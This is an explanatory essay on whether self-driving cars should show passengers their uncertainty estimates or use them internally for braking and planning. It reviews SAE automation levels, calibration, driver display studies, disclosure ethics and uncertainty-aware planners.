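# Should a self-driving car show passengers its confidence or act on it internally?

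## Who sits in the car and what the car is unsure of

The software in a self-driving car uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what is on the road, where each thing will be a few seconds later, and which path and speed to take. Few of these estimates are certain, so the software gives many of them a probability. Researchers disagree about whether to show these probabilities to the people in the car or leave the car to adjust its driving based on them.

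A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. A pedestrian stands at the kerb 30 metres ahead, and the software estimates a 5% chance that she will step into the road. The car will reach her in a little over two seconds. It could tell the passenger about the 5%, slow down, or do both. She will most likely stay where she is, but if she steps out she may be killed, which makes the 5% awkward both to display and to act on.

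### What the occupant has to do

Much depends on whether the person in the car is only a passenger or still has driving duties. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used to classify occupants, divides automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Most of its detail concerns the machine, but the duty each level leaves to the human is what matters in the case of the pedestrian at the kerb.

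At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver, who must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. This driver should already have seen the pedestrian. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person, called a "fallback-ready user", may look away but must start driving when the car issues a takeover request. At Levels 4 and 5 everyone on board is a passenger, with "no role in the operation of that vehicle". If something fails, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a safe stopped state. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that it isn't limited to certain places or conditions.

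A person's role depends on the feature in use more than on the seat. Someone in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature is a driver on the slip road, a passenger on the motorway and a driver again after the exit. The car may alert this person that the exit is near. SAE International does not count the alert as a request to intervene, because the car stops safely by itself if the passenger sleeps through it. Passengers can still ask the car to disengage or to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, though the car may delay the disengagement.

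These roles describe what people are meant to do under the system's design. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and many people may not know which role they have. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025), 37 employees of a German road research institute read an explanation of the three roles and then watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems. Participants who saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot" answered half of the questions about their own role correctly, compared with 73% for those who saw descriptive names and short reminders of their duties. Both groups had a relatively poor grasp of the Level 4 system, in which they have no duties. The sample is small, and none of the participants worked in automotive engineering, but staff of a road research institute are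 unlikely to be less informed than the general public. A person who doesn't realise they are a passenger could easily take a falling confidence number on a screen as a signal to act.

Driverless cars already carry many passengers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports regulator data showing that Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Fallback-ready users have become rarer now that Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot, the only certified Level 3 system that American drivers could buy. It worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 version for speeds up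 to 130 km/h, with no firm date, according to Auto.cz, in *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*.

Research on displaying a car's uncertainty tends to focus on drivers who may have to take over. *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (Kunze, 2019), a doctoral thesis on such displays, addresses imperfect systems that rely on a human to do so. These findings may not apply to passengers in the back seat of a robotaxi.

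### One pedestrian, three probabilities

The software processes the woman at the kerb in stages. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that a car must detect and recognise the objects around it, then estimate where the moving ones will go, before it can plan a safe path. Each stage can produce a probability of something quite different.

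Suppose the detection stage gives "87% pedestrian". The software has detected something upright at the kerb and divided 100% among its available labels: 87% for a pedestrian, perhaps 9% for a cyclist standing beside a bicycle and 4% for a signpost. The estimate is about what the object is now, and a closer look could show whether it is a pedestrian.

"5% will cross" comes from the prediction stage. It concerns a future event that no sensor can measure yet, and the woman herself may not have decided. The figure also needs a time window, since a 5% chance that she steps out within three seconds is far more urgent than a 5% chance within a minute. Colley and colleagues note that predictions grow less certain the further ahead they reach. They treat a pedestrian's behaviour as having two possible outcomes, crossing or not crossing, whereas another vehicle might drive on, turn off, turn around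 or stop. An earlier display they describe reduced the pedestrian's intention to three states: crossing, remaining on the pavement, and uncertain.

The planner is the part of the driving system that chooses path and speed, and at this stage a figure such as "0.01% chance of collision" can appear. This one depends on what the car itself does. In rough form:

chance of collision = chance that she is a pedestrian × chance that a pedestrian there steps out × chance that the car hits her if she does

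Only the last factor changes with the plan. Imagine that slowing early cuts it to 0.23%. Then the product is 0.87 × 0.05 × 0.0023, or about 0.01%. Imagine instead that holding 50 km/h leaves it at 20%. The product is now about 0.9%, nearly ninety times as high, while the 87% and the 5% have not moved. (The 0.23% and the 20% are invented, and the sum ignores the chance that a cyclist or a misread object enters the road.)

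A confidence figure is the probability that the car gives to one of its own detections, predictions or decisions, whether it appears as a number, a bar or a colour. The numbers 87, 5 and 0.01 can all describe the same second of driving, and a high number is reassuring in the first case but alarming in the other two. The 5% could also appear on a screen as "95% confident that she will stay". An occupant learns very little from the figure without a label that identifies which detection, prediction or decision it refers to.

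Each stage also has to pass its uncertainty to the next. If detection passes along only its top label, "pedestrian", the remaining 13% is lost and the later stages treat the label as certain. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) describes a proposal by McAllister and colleagues to have every subsystem take in the uncertainty of the one before it and pass it on. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues compared two designs that passed on uncertainty to different degrees, and found that doing so helped in complex simulated traffic.

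A small uncertainty can matter more than a large one. The software might give even odds that an object on the pavement is a litter bin or a postbox, but the car would drive past it the same way in either case. The 5% for the pedestrian is a much smaller uncertainty and could well change the plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) judges an uncertainty by whether resolving it would change what the car does. By that standard, a screen that showed the car's largest uncertainties would often highlight the wrong object.

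### Noise and unfamiliar scenes

The same 5% can have two different origins, and *UECP* (2026), a paper on cars that pool their sensor data, gives the standard distinction. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from sensor noise, measurement error and variation in the surroundings. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, because its training data were limited or did not cover the situation. Fog, one of Kunze's examples, mostly produces the aleatoric kind, although a model trained without examples of fog would have both.

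Suppose the training data contain thousands of people who stood at the kerb like this woman and looked the way she is looking, and that one in twenty of them stepped out. The software's 5% estimate then reflects a real regularity, and another thousand recordings would barely change it, because the remaining uncertainty is chance. Now suppose that she is carrying a sheet of plywood that hides her head and most of her body, and that the training data contain nothing similar. The software may still produce 5%, but that estimate has almost no data behind it, and recordings of similar cases might change it a lot.

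Engineers can roughly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate the epistemic kind, they can train several neural networks on the same task and compare the answers (a "deep ensemble"), or run one network several times with random parts of it switched off ("Monte Carlo dropout"). Five networks that give 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6% have the same 5% average as five that give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 19%, but the wider spread in the second set is a sign that the scene may be unfamiliar. To estimate the aleatoric kind, engineers can train a single network to output the likely spread of its error along with its estimate, in one pass.

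A single confidence figure hides all of this. Someone who reads "5%" cannot tell a well-founded 5% from a guess. The difference affects what should happen next, because doubt from distance or poor light tends to shrink as the car gets closer, while doubt from an unfamiliar scene may remain even with more sensor data.

### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

The software's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the software is right. If calibrated software gives 90% to "this is a pedestrian" ten times, about nine of the ten objects turn out to be pedestrians. Software that is repeatedly right only six times out of ten at that confidence is overconfident, and software that is repeatedly right all ten times is underconfident.

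Ten cases can illustrate the idea but are too few to test it. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would get exactly nine out of ten only about 39% of the time, and all ten about 35%. The number of cases needed rises as the probabilities fall. To check the 5%, engineers would want hundreds of similar people at similar kerbs. At 0.01%, they should expect one collision in ten thousand comparable moments, so collision estimates are much harder to check against real events than detections are. These checks matter for the car's internal decisions as well as for what it shows passengers, since planners that use probabilities may be sensitive to miscalibrated ones, as Shah and colleagues warn.

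Calibrated estimates can also be uninformative. If 5% of people standing at kerbs step into the road, software that gives each of them a 5% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish a woman who is edging forward from a man who is reading his phone.

Calibrated *trust* is a property of the person, and Colley and colleagues describe it as trust appropriate to what the system can do. People who trust the system too much (overtrust) misuse it, like a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road. People who trust it too little (undertrust) don't use it, like someone who refuses a robotaxi that is safer than the cab they take instead. A display that raises trust therefore helps only people who trusted the car too little to begin with.

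A car's confidence can be well calibrated even when a passenger's trust in the car is not. The 87% could be perfectly calibrated and a passenger could still read it as a 13% chance of running someone over. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work which argued that people in cars easily misread percentages or don't understand them at all. A commuter who has taken two hundred robotaxi rides, meanwhile, might trust the car about as much as it deserves without ever having seen a probability. The car's internal figures could even be somewhat off, provided that it drives cautiously enough to compensate. Trust is an attitude to the whole car, including what it does when its estimates are poor, while a confidence figure describes one estimate at one moment, so experiments have to measure the two separately.

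### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question at the kerb. The first is to show occupants the confidence figure so that they can judge how far to rely on the car at that moment, as Kunze proposes for people who may have to take over. The second is for the car to act on the figure internally by slowing, waiting, stopping or calling on remote assistance (staff outside the car who answer its questions or suggest a path without steering it live). *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calls this use of uncertainty rare so far. The third is a plan display, a screen or voice that tells occupants what the car has detected and what it will do next, such as "slowing for a pedestrian", without giving probabilities.

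## The case for showing the car's confidence

Kunze opens his thesis by comparing two car journeys. In the first, an old friend who has always driven well is at the wheel, and the passenger hardly looks at the road. In the second, the driver is a visibly anxious young stranger, and the passenger watches closely. A self-driving car could resemble the friend on a clear motorway and the stranger ten minutes later in fog, but its passengers have few signs of the change. Kunze doesn't think they could memorise the system's limits beforehand, since even its developers may not know all of them. He proposes showing passengers how uncertain the system is from moment to moment.

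Supporters can argue that people trust a car too much when it looks infallible, and that showing its confidence lets them match their attention to the risk. They can also make a moral argument that people whose lives depend on the car have a right to know how sure it is, even if knowing makes them no safer. Experiments can test only the first argument, and most of those experiments have used drivers rather than passengers.

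### Trust in a car that looks infallible

*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes the practical argument as a chain of effects. Trust influences how people divide their attention between the road and other tasks. Attention affects their situation awareness, which is what they notice around the car, whether they understand it, and whether they can foresee what will happen next. Situation awareness affects how well they drive if they suddenly have to take over. When a system works faultlessly for hours, people have good reason to look away from the road, and they may still be looking away when it fails.

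Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) write in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* that reliability promotes trust but may make people worse at monitoring. IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, warns that drivers tend to become less attentive as they use Level 2 systems, even though cars using these systems can still drift abruptly out of a lane.

Trust can also form quickly. In the experiment behind *Do you trust me?*, people rode in a car that seemed to drive itself while an experimenter in the back seat secretly controlled it. After a couple of hours on public roads, most of them did nothing when a hazard suddenly appeared and the car steered around it. The researchers interpreted this as trust, although they did not measure trust with a questionnaire. It is hard to say whether people trusted the car too much, because it was already avoiding the hazard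 and grabbing the wheel might have made things worse.

High trust becomes a problem when it stays high as the car becomes less reliable. A system might handle 95% of difficult moments in clear weather and 65% in fog, while its driver trusts it 80% in both. If half of the difficult moments come in fog, the driver's trust matches the system's average reliability but is too low in clear weather and too high in fog. Kunze and colleagues borrow the term *resolution* for how well a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Supporters of confidence displays hope to improve this driver's resolution.

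### Drivers who could see the car's confidence

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers worked on other tasks while a highly automated system drove, but had to cooperate with the system to drive safely. When the system was uncertain, one group saw a symbol of a confused face holding out its open palms, and the other group did not. All the drivers experienced both high and low system reliability.

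When the automation failed, the drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision (the seconds left before impact if both vehicles keep their speed and course), which gave them more time to brake or steer. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to know better that the system could fail. They trusted the system more than the other group did.

Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in simulated snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel, like a phone's signal bars, which filled up as the car became more confident that it could drive itself. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020), a later paper by researchers at Honda and Delft University of Technology, classifies the system as Level 2, which means the drivers still had to watch the road. Drivers who saw the bars took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from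 the road. They also trusted the automation less.

The experiment by Kunze and colleagues used a Level 3 system, so its 34 participants had to be ready to take over on request. For 20 minutes the car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 mph while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group saw an animated heartbeat on the dashboard with its rate displayed beside it, and the rate rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. Each participant received one takeover request, seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was passing on the right.

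Participants with the heartbeat display kept a larger margin. Their minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, against 1.64 seconds for the group without it. At 70 mph, a car covers about 35 metres in the extra 1.13 seconds. They also swerved less sharply. They responded in 2.1 seconds, against 2.4 for the other group, but chance could explain that difference. *Feeling Uncertain* nevertheless counts this study among those that found faster takeovers.

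The improvement probably came from what people already knew about the traffic. Earlier in the drive, the researchers had frozen the simulation without warning, blanked the screens and asked about the surroundings. The heartbeat group answered more of these questions correctly.

The trust ratings may be even more useful to supporters. In the heartbeat group, trust fell as the fog thickened, and people looked at the road more. The other group saw the same fog, but their trust did not fall as it thickened. People can apparently see a cause of the car's uncertainty without concluding that the car is uncertain.

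The heartbeat also had drawbacks. People who had it reported more effort and completed less of the tablet task, even in clear air. They spent about 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat, which kept their eyes off the road. Kunze and colleagues doubt people would make this effort for long in a car that seems to be driving safely.

Better-calibrated trust does not always make driving safer. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen used augmented reality cues (graphics laid over the view of the road) to show drivers what the car's sensors could detect. The drivers adjusted their trust better and liked the cues, but Dikmen found no major safety benefit.

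### Why trust rose in one study and fell in another

Beller's symbol raised trust, but Helldin's bars lowered it. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) still lists these results as opposites. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either study in 2025 or 2026.

The displays differed. Beller's drivers saw the symbol only in unclear situations, so they could take its absence as a sign that all was well. Helldin's drivers saw the bars throughout a drive in snow, which constantly reminded them that the car might struggle. The face in Beller's symbol may also have helped. Kunze and colleagues expected their heartbeat display to raise trust because earlier research had linked humanlike features with trust. It didn't, and they suggest that the effect depends on features people easily recognise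 as human, such as a face.

The comparison groups also matter, because Beller's drivers without the symbol got no warning from the system before failures, and people quickly lose trust in a machine that fails unexpectedly. The symbol may have raised trust mainly by making failures less surprising. All of this is guesswork, because the two studies differed in several ways at once.

Average trust over a drive also depends on how much bad weather the experimenters include. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good display raises trust from 70 to 80 in clear weather and lowers it from 70 to 40 in fog. With nine minutes of clear weather for every minute of fog, average trust rises to 76. With equal amounts of each, it falls to 60, so the same display would seem to raise trust in one experiment and lower it in the other. Kunze and colleagues found the fall in fog but no significant rise in clear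 weather, so their data support only half of this explanation.

Lower trust can be the right result. A car deserves less trust in snow, where it can barely follow its lane, than on a dry road, and a driver who realises this is better prepared to take over. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) report in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* that Helldin's team interpreted their result this way. But a display that simply made everyone nervous would also lower trust. To show that trust has become better calibrated, researchers have to compare it with the car's reliability, or at least with something that affects reliability, as Kunze and colleagues did with the fog.

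Helldin's drivers took over faster, which is some evidence that their lower trust was healthy. But they also looked away from the road more, which is strange because people in the heartbeat experiment who checked the road and the dashboard more often tended to trust the car less. Perhaps Helldin's drivers had moved some of their trust from the car to the bars and felt free to look away while the bars were high, which would be sensible only if the bars were accurate.

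### Displays that are easy to miss

A silent display can help only people who notice it. Gerber and colleagues tested this with 215 people, far more than in the other experiments here. During a 14-minute simulated drive, participants had to be ready to take over the driving while they watched short documentaries on a head-up display, a see-through image in front of the road. One group saw only the films. A second group also saw bars beside the film that grew and changed from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the picture disappeared when uncertainty passed a threshold, and the words "check environment" replaced it. The fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

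People who had only the films looked at them for 473 seconds on average, and those who also had the bars looked for 512. The small increase could be chance, but the bars did not draw people's eyes to the road. Interruptions cut the average to 376 seconds, and interruptions with bars cut it to 355. Even while the films were playing, people in the two interrupted groups looked at them less than the others did. The drive was a video recording, so the results show where people looked but not how well they would have taken over the driving.

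This complicates the practical argument for showing confidence, because the interruption worked without giving anyone a confidence level. The system switched off the film when it was uncertain, and the viewer only had to look up. The bars seem to have helped somewhat as a warning before an interruption, since people who had both bars and interruptions reacted faster to a pedestrian near the end of the drive than people who had only interruptions.

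Sound may help for a similar reason. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues compared three-stage feedback about the automation's confidence with and without sound. Their findings suggest that people take over from the car better after feedback they can both see and hear than after visual feedback alone or no feedback.

Kunze tried to reduce the effort by moving the display to the edge of people's vision, where they could notice a change without looking straight at it. According to *Feeling Uncertain*, this version used vibration for the highest level of uncertainty. In a simulator, people glanced at this display less often than at the heartbeat and reported less effort, and Kunze found that the benefits for driving and trust remained. He also tested displays with more detail about which of the car's functions were uncertain,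 and concluded that designers need to watch the workload when adding such detail. That workload is a problem for anyone who wants to show both the 87% and the 5% for the pedestrian at the kerb, because the labels that tell them apart take time to read.

*Feeling Uncertain* describes a test of a vibrating belt. The 14 participants drove a simulated car themselves, with an assistance system, so there was no automated driver to take over from. The belt vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from, and more strongly as a collision came nearer. When a vehicle was approaching but the system could not determine its lane, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions.

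The drivers generally understood the signal. In a foggy tunnel, they rated the belt as more useful with the sweeping vibration than without it. But the sweeping vibration began nine seconds before a possible collision, when the other vehicle was roughly 100 metres away at the speeds in the experiment, whereas the belt without it stayed silent until the vehicle came within 33 metres. The drivers were therefore comparing an early, vague warning with a late, precise one. Their preference supports sharing uncertain information with someone who is driving. It is much weaker evidence on whether a confidence level would improve information that the driver already has.

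### Confidence that does not match the risk

In the heartbeat experiment, the researchers made the number follow the fog exactly, and the takeover request came when the number was highest. In Gerber and colleagues' study, 18 experts supplied the uncertainty values by turning a mouse wheel while watching the recorded drive. Neither study took its confidence level from a working car, which might be confident when it is wrong.

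The heartbeat and the seven bars showed the car's overall ability to cope with the conditions, but not whether the uncertainty was about an object, a prediction or the car's own plan. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* mentions criticism in earlier work that abstract displays might obscure the source of the uncertainty. The experiments therefore give more support for showing a general sign that the car is having difficulty than for showing a specific probability, such as "87% pedestrian".

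In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts varied the accuracy of the confidence information shown to 20 people in a simulated semi-autonomous vehicle. When the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability, participants made more correct decisions about whether to take over and trusted the system more. The sample is small, but the result fits the practical argument, which depends on people being able to believe the confidence level they see.

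*An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues, 2016) examined how drivers respond when few warnings are followed by a failure. The 34 volunteers spent 32 minutes on a simulated motorway with 16 places where the car might drift out of its lane. A notification of reduced confidence asked the driver to be especially vigilant. For some drivers, a real failure followed every notification, while for others it followed only a few.

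Drivers were least likely to take over early when few notifications had been followed by a failure and they could not see why the car would drift. Some of them also responded later, whereas fewer drivers responded late when every notification had been right. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect. Drivers rated the system with notifications as useful and acceptable in every condition, so favourable ratings are weak evidence that a confidence display works.

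Good calibration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a car's displayed confidence drops once an hour, and the person has to take over after one drop in 500. The display could correctly give a 0.2% chance of failure each time, but 499 of the 500 drops would still lead to nothing. Most people would stop looking at the display long before the drop that required them to take over. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that even a single failure in their 20-minute drive was more than people should expect on real roads. As cars improve, the experiments become less like ordinary driving.

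### The right to know

The moral argument does not depend on these results. Even if a perfect experiment proved that confidence displays did not improve anyone's driving, a supporter could still object that the company has no right to keep its estimate of the danger from the passenger, because she is the one who may die.

Doctors follow a similar rule when they tell patients about the risks of an anaesthetic, even though the patients will be unconscious and unable to do anything if it goes wrong. Telling them respects their right to decide what happens to their bodies, and would do so even if informed patients recovered no better than others. A robotaxi passenger also entrusts her body to someone else, so she arguably has the same right to be told about the risks.

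Patients hear about the risks before an operation, when they can still refuse, and surgeons don't wake them partway through to update them. Similarly, consent is mainly a reason to inform passengers before they get in, for instance about the car's crash record, the weather it handles badly and how often it needs help from remote staff. A live confidence figure matters for consent when conditions change during the ride. Someone who agreed to a ride on dry roads did not clearly agree to one in heavy snow, and she may want to end the trip.

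The company's duty not to mislead passengers is stricter than its duty to volunteer information. Few people would call airline pilots dishonest for not announcing every moment of doubt. But a screen can mislead even if every object on it is real. If the software gives 55% to "pedestrian" and the screen draws the pedestrian as sharply as it would at 99%, the passenger gets a false impression of the car's confidence. The company could correct this without showing a percentage, either by drawing uncertain objects faintly or by removing the screen.

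An accurate percentage can also mislead a passenger who misreads it. If the display is meant to inform passengers, the company has to check what they understand from it. It could also leave the figures off the screen and give them to anyone who asks, which would respect passengers who would rather not know.

The moral argument also applies to pedestrians, who have more to lose than passengers and never agreed to the risk. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), which treats communicating uncertainty as a key part of making algorithms transparent, describes a study of two ways a car could show pedestrians how confident it was in its decision to give way at a crossing. One put the confidence level on an external display beside the car's intention, and the other expressed the uncertainty through the car's movement. The display worked better, and people preferred it.

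Displaying higher confidence also made pedestrians view the car more favourably, which gives companies a commercial reason to show high numbers. A right to see the car's confidence would be worth little unless someone outside the company could check that the figures were calibrated.

### Passengers who cannot take over

The main objection to the driver studies is that their participants had a job to do. Helldin's drivers had to supervise a Level 2 system, the participants in the heartbeat experiment had to respond to a takeover request, and the people with the vibrating belt were already driving. Gerber's participants watched films but were told to stay ready to drive.

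Suppose a robotaxi passenger rides through the same fog as the participants in the heartbeat experiment. When the displayed number climbs to 140, she trusts the car less, puts down her phone and notices the vehicle passing on the right. Her trust is better calibrated and her situation awareness has improved, but the car will come just as close to the stopped vehicle as if she had been asleep. In the experiment, the extra 1.1 seconds came from people who could brake and steer.

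The over-trust argument is much weaker for the same reason. A robotaxi passenger who falls asleep isn't misusing the car. She could still trust it too much when deciding whether to ride in a snowstorm, but she decides before the trip, and the car's record in snow would be more informative than a live confidence figure. This is consistent with Kunze, who writes that the problems he wants to solve will last "until the automobile truly becomes an automobile".

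Some of the practical argument still applies to people who change roles during a trip. Information about fog or heavy traffic beyond the motorway exit could help someone prepare to drive again. In the experiment, the heartbeat display made participants' trust vary with the fog, and it may do the same for passengers, who can also read the display. But the participants knew they might have to drive, so they had more reason to pay attention than a passenger does. Whether better calibrated trust helps a passenger depends on what she can do with it.

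The moral argument applies to passengers at least as strongly as to drivers, because a passenger has handed over all of the driving and can't take the wheel if she doubts the car. She therefore has a strong claim to truthful information before the ride and to a screen that doesn't overstate the car's certainty. Her claim to a live confidence figure is weaker, because it depends on whether she would understand the figure and want to see it.

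## The case for having the car act on its own uncertainty

The car gets the uncertainty estimate first and in the most detail, and it can respond in a fraction of a second, while a passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no way to brake for a pedestrian at the kerb. Supporters of having the car act on its uncertainty internally therefore conclude that the planner should use the estimate to adjust the car's speed.

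A confidence figure on a screen would show passengers only a tiny part of the information the planner receives. In the simulations in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025), the prediction software gave six possible paths for each of the other road users, each path with its own probability. At a junction with 12 road users, the planner processed all 72 paths in under a tenth of a second. A passenger needs about a second to read a single number, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

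A passenger may know things the car doesn't, though, such as that the school on the corner is about to let out or that the woman at the kerb is a neighbour waiting for a lift. To use that knowledge, the passenger needs a way to tell the car to slow down, which a confidence figure doesn't provide.

These premises don't give anyone a reason to hide the estimate either, since the car can send the same number to the planner and to a screen. McAllister, Gal and colleagues set out the engineering side of this case in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), and they wanted the car to do both. They thought a car should explain its decisions to passengers and follow their requests when these were safe and legal. The displays they suggested included a heat map of the software's uncertainty and an alarm for when the car can't determine what to do and the passenger must take control.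 The alarm is an odd fit for the fully driverless cars they had in mind, because it relies on a passenger to act as the driver.

### When a small chance is enough to brake

McAllister and colleagues recommend Bayesian decision theory. In effect, the software scores how bad each outcome would be, multiplies the score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the lowest expected score.

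In the simplest case the car can only brake or drive on. Let p be the chance that someone will be in its path. Braking for nothing has a cost, C_brake, which covers the delay, the jolt and the risk of a crash from behind. Hitting someone has a much larger cost, C_hit. Assume that braking always prevents the collision. Then the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_brake, because the braking is wasted only if the path stays clear, and the expected cost of driving on is p × C_hit. Braking is the better choice when

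p × C_hit > (1 − p) × C_brake

and the two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A car that estimates a 95% chance that the way is clear also estimates a 5% chance that it is blocked, which is about 50 times the threshold. If braking for nothing counts as 1 unit of harm, driving on has an expected harm of 50, against 0.95 for braking. The car should already be braking, even though most passengers would probably find "95% clear" reassuring.

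The ratio of 1,000 is invented, and the threshold depends heavily on it. A ratio of 100 raises the threshold to about 1%, while a ratio of a million lowers it to one in a million, at which the car could hardly drive past a pedestrian. Someone at the company has to choose, even if the choice is scattered across the software's settings and nobody writes down a ratio. McAllister and colleagues suggest that users might adjust the balance between safety and other aims, but a passenger in a hurry who gave collisions less weight would mostly be risking the lives of people outside the car.

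Low thresholds also require precise estimates. The software has to distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance, because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A car that stopped for every pedestrian with a 5% chance of stepping into the road would stop unnecessarily 19 times out of 20. Careful human drivers slow down instead, which works well.

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

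A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. Because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, a modest drop in speed shortens it a lot. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 10 metres from 30 km/h.

Suppose the woman steps out when the car is 15 metres away. A car travelling at 30 km/h stops 5 metres short of her, but one travelling at 50 km/h is still doing about 35 km/h when it reaches her.

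Covering 30 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 adds only about a second and a half to the trip. It also gives the sensors more time to detect what she does next, so the 5% may change to nearly 0% or nearly 100% while the car can still respond.

But the car has to start braking early. At a gentle 2 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to slow from 50 to 30 km/h, so if it starts 30 metres away, it reaches 30 km/h only as it passes her. To slow to 30 km/h with 15 metres to go, it would have to start about 46 metres away. Predictions are less certain at that distance, so a planner that waits for a confident one will often brake too late.

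### Getting the probabilities to the planner

The planner can respond to a 5% chance only if the earlier stages pass it on. McAllister and colleagues illustrate this with an oncoming car that is about to turn across the road. The software detects the car but misses that it is in the turning lane and that its indicator is flashing. If the detection stage passes on only its best guess, the prediction stage will have the car going straight on, and the planner will keep going and crash. If the detection stage makes the same mistakes but also passes on the chance that it has misread the lane and the indicator, the prediction stage can give the turn a realistic probability, and the planner can slow down and avoid the crash.

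This was a thought experiment. McAllister and colleagues proposed producing such probabilities with Bayesian deep learning, in which the network's internal settings are uncertain and its outputs reflect that uncertainty. They considered passing along so much information quickly enough for a moving car to be an open problem.

Shah and colleagues ran a related comparison in simulated traffic, using the same planner with two prediction models, HAICU and Trajectron++. Only HAICU could take in probabilities for each object's type. When the car planned 8 seconds ahead, it scored 0.79 out of 1 for overall driving with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. At 3 seconds, the scores were 0.72 and 0.64.

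HAICU's best predictions over 8 seconds were on average about a metre less accurate than those of the competing model. HAICU still led to better driving, apparently because it estimated more realistically how far off its predictions might be. A planner that uses probabilities can benefit more from a realistic estimate of uncertainty than from a slightly more accurate best guess.

However, the simulated scenes contained no probabilities for object type, which HAICU was designed to use, so the result is weak evidence for passing on those probabilities. A crude model that assumed every vehicle would keep its speed and direction scored 0.72 at 8 seconds, compared with HAICU's 0.79, and chance might explain the gap.

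### Limits on the chance of collision

The planner in these simulations had a limit on the chance of collision at each step, which engineers call a chance constraint. It didn't weigh the harm of a collision against the downsides of braking. Around each vehicle's predicted position, the planner marked out a zone that would contain the vehicle with a chosen probability, enlarged it to allow for the size of both vehicles, and ruled out any plan that entered it. More uncertain predictions have larger zones, so the car automatically stays further away from vehicles that are hard to predict.

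For the woman at the kerb, a 0.1% limit on collision risk would rule out holding 50 km/h (about 0.9%) but allow slowing early (about 0.01%). The planner could then choose the quickest or smoothest of the remaining plans.

Small risks add up over many trips. A car that reached a 0.1% limit on collision risk on a thousand separate occasions would have a 63% chance of at least one collision, so engineers have to set the limit far below what might seem tolerable on a single street.

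### Plans that keep a safe option open

A single plan that is safe in every likely future can be very cautious, because it has to allow for both the woman staying and her stepping out. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners that use branching plans, which start the same way and then divide. For the woman, the shared part might be a second of gentle braking, after which the car either returns to 50 km/h or stops. The planner has to check in advance that both branches are possible, and in particular that the shared part leaves enough road to stop.

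Bouzidi and colleagues compared several planners in 100 simulated merges with three other vehicles.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the most likely future | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan for the four likeliest futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

The branching car was the fastest of the three and gave the smoothest ride. It gave up fewer merges because it could commit to a gap later, when it had more information. However, no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, which would be terrible on real roads. Another limitation is that the other vehicles followed a standard formula for driver behaviour.

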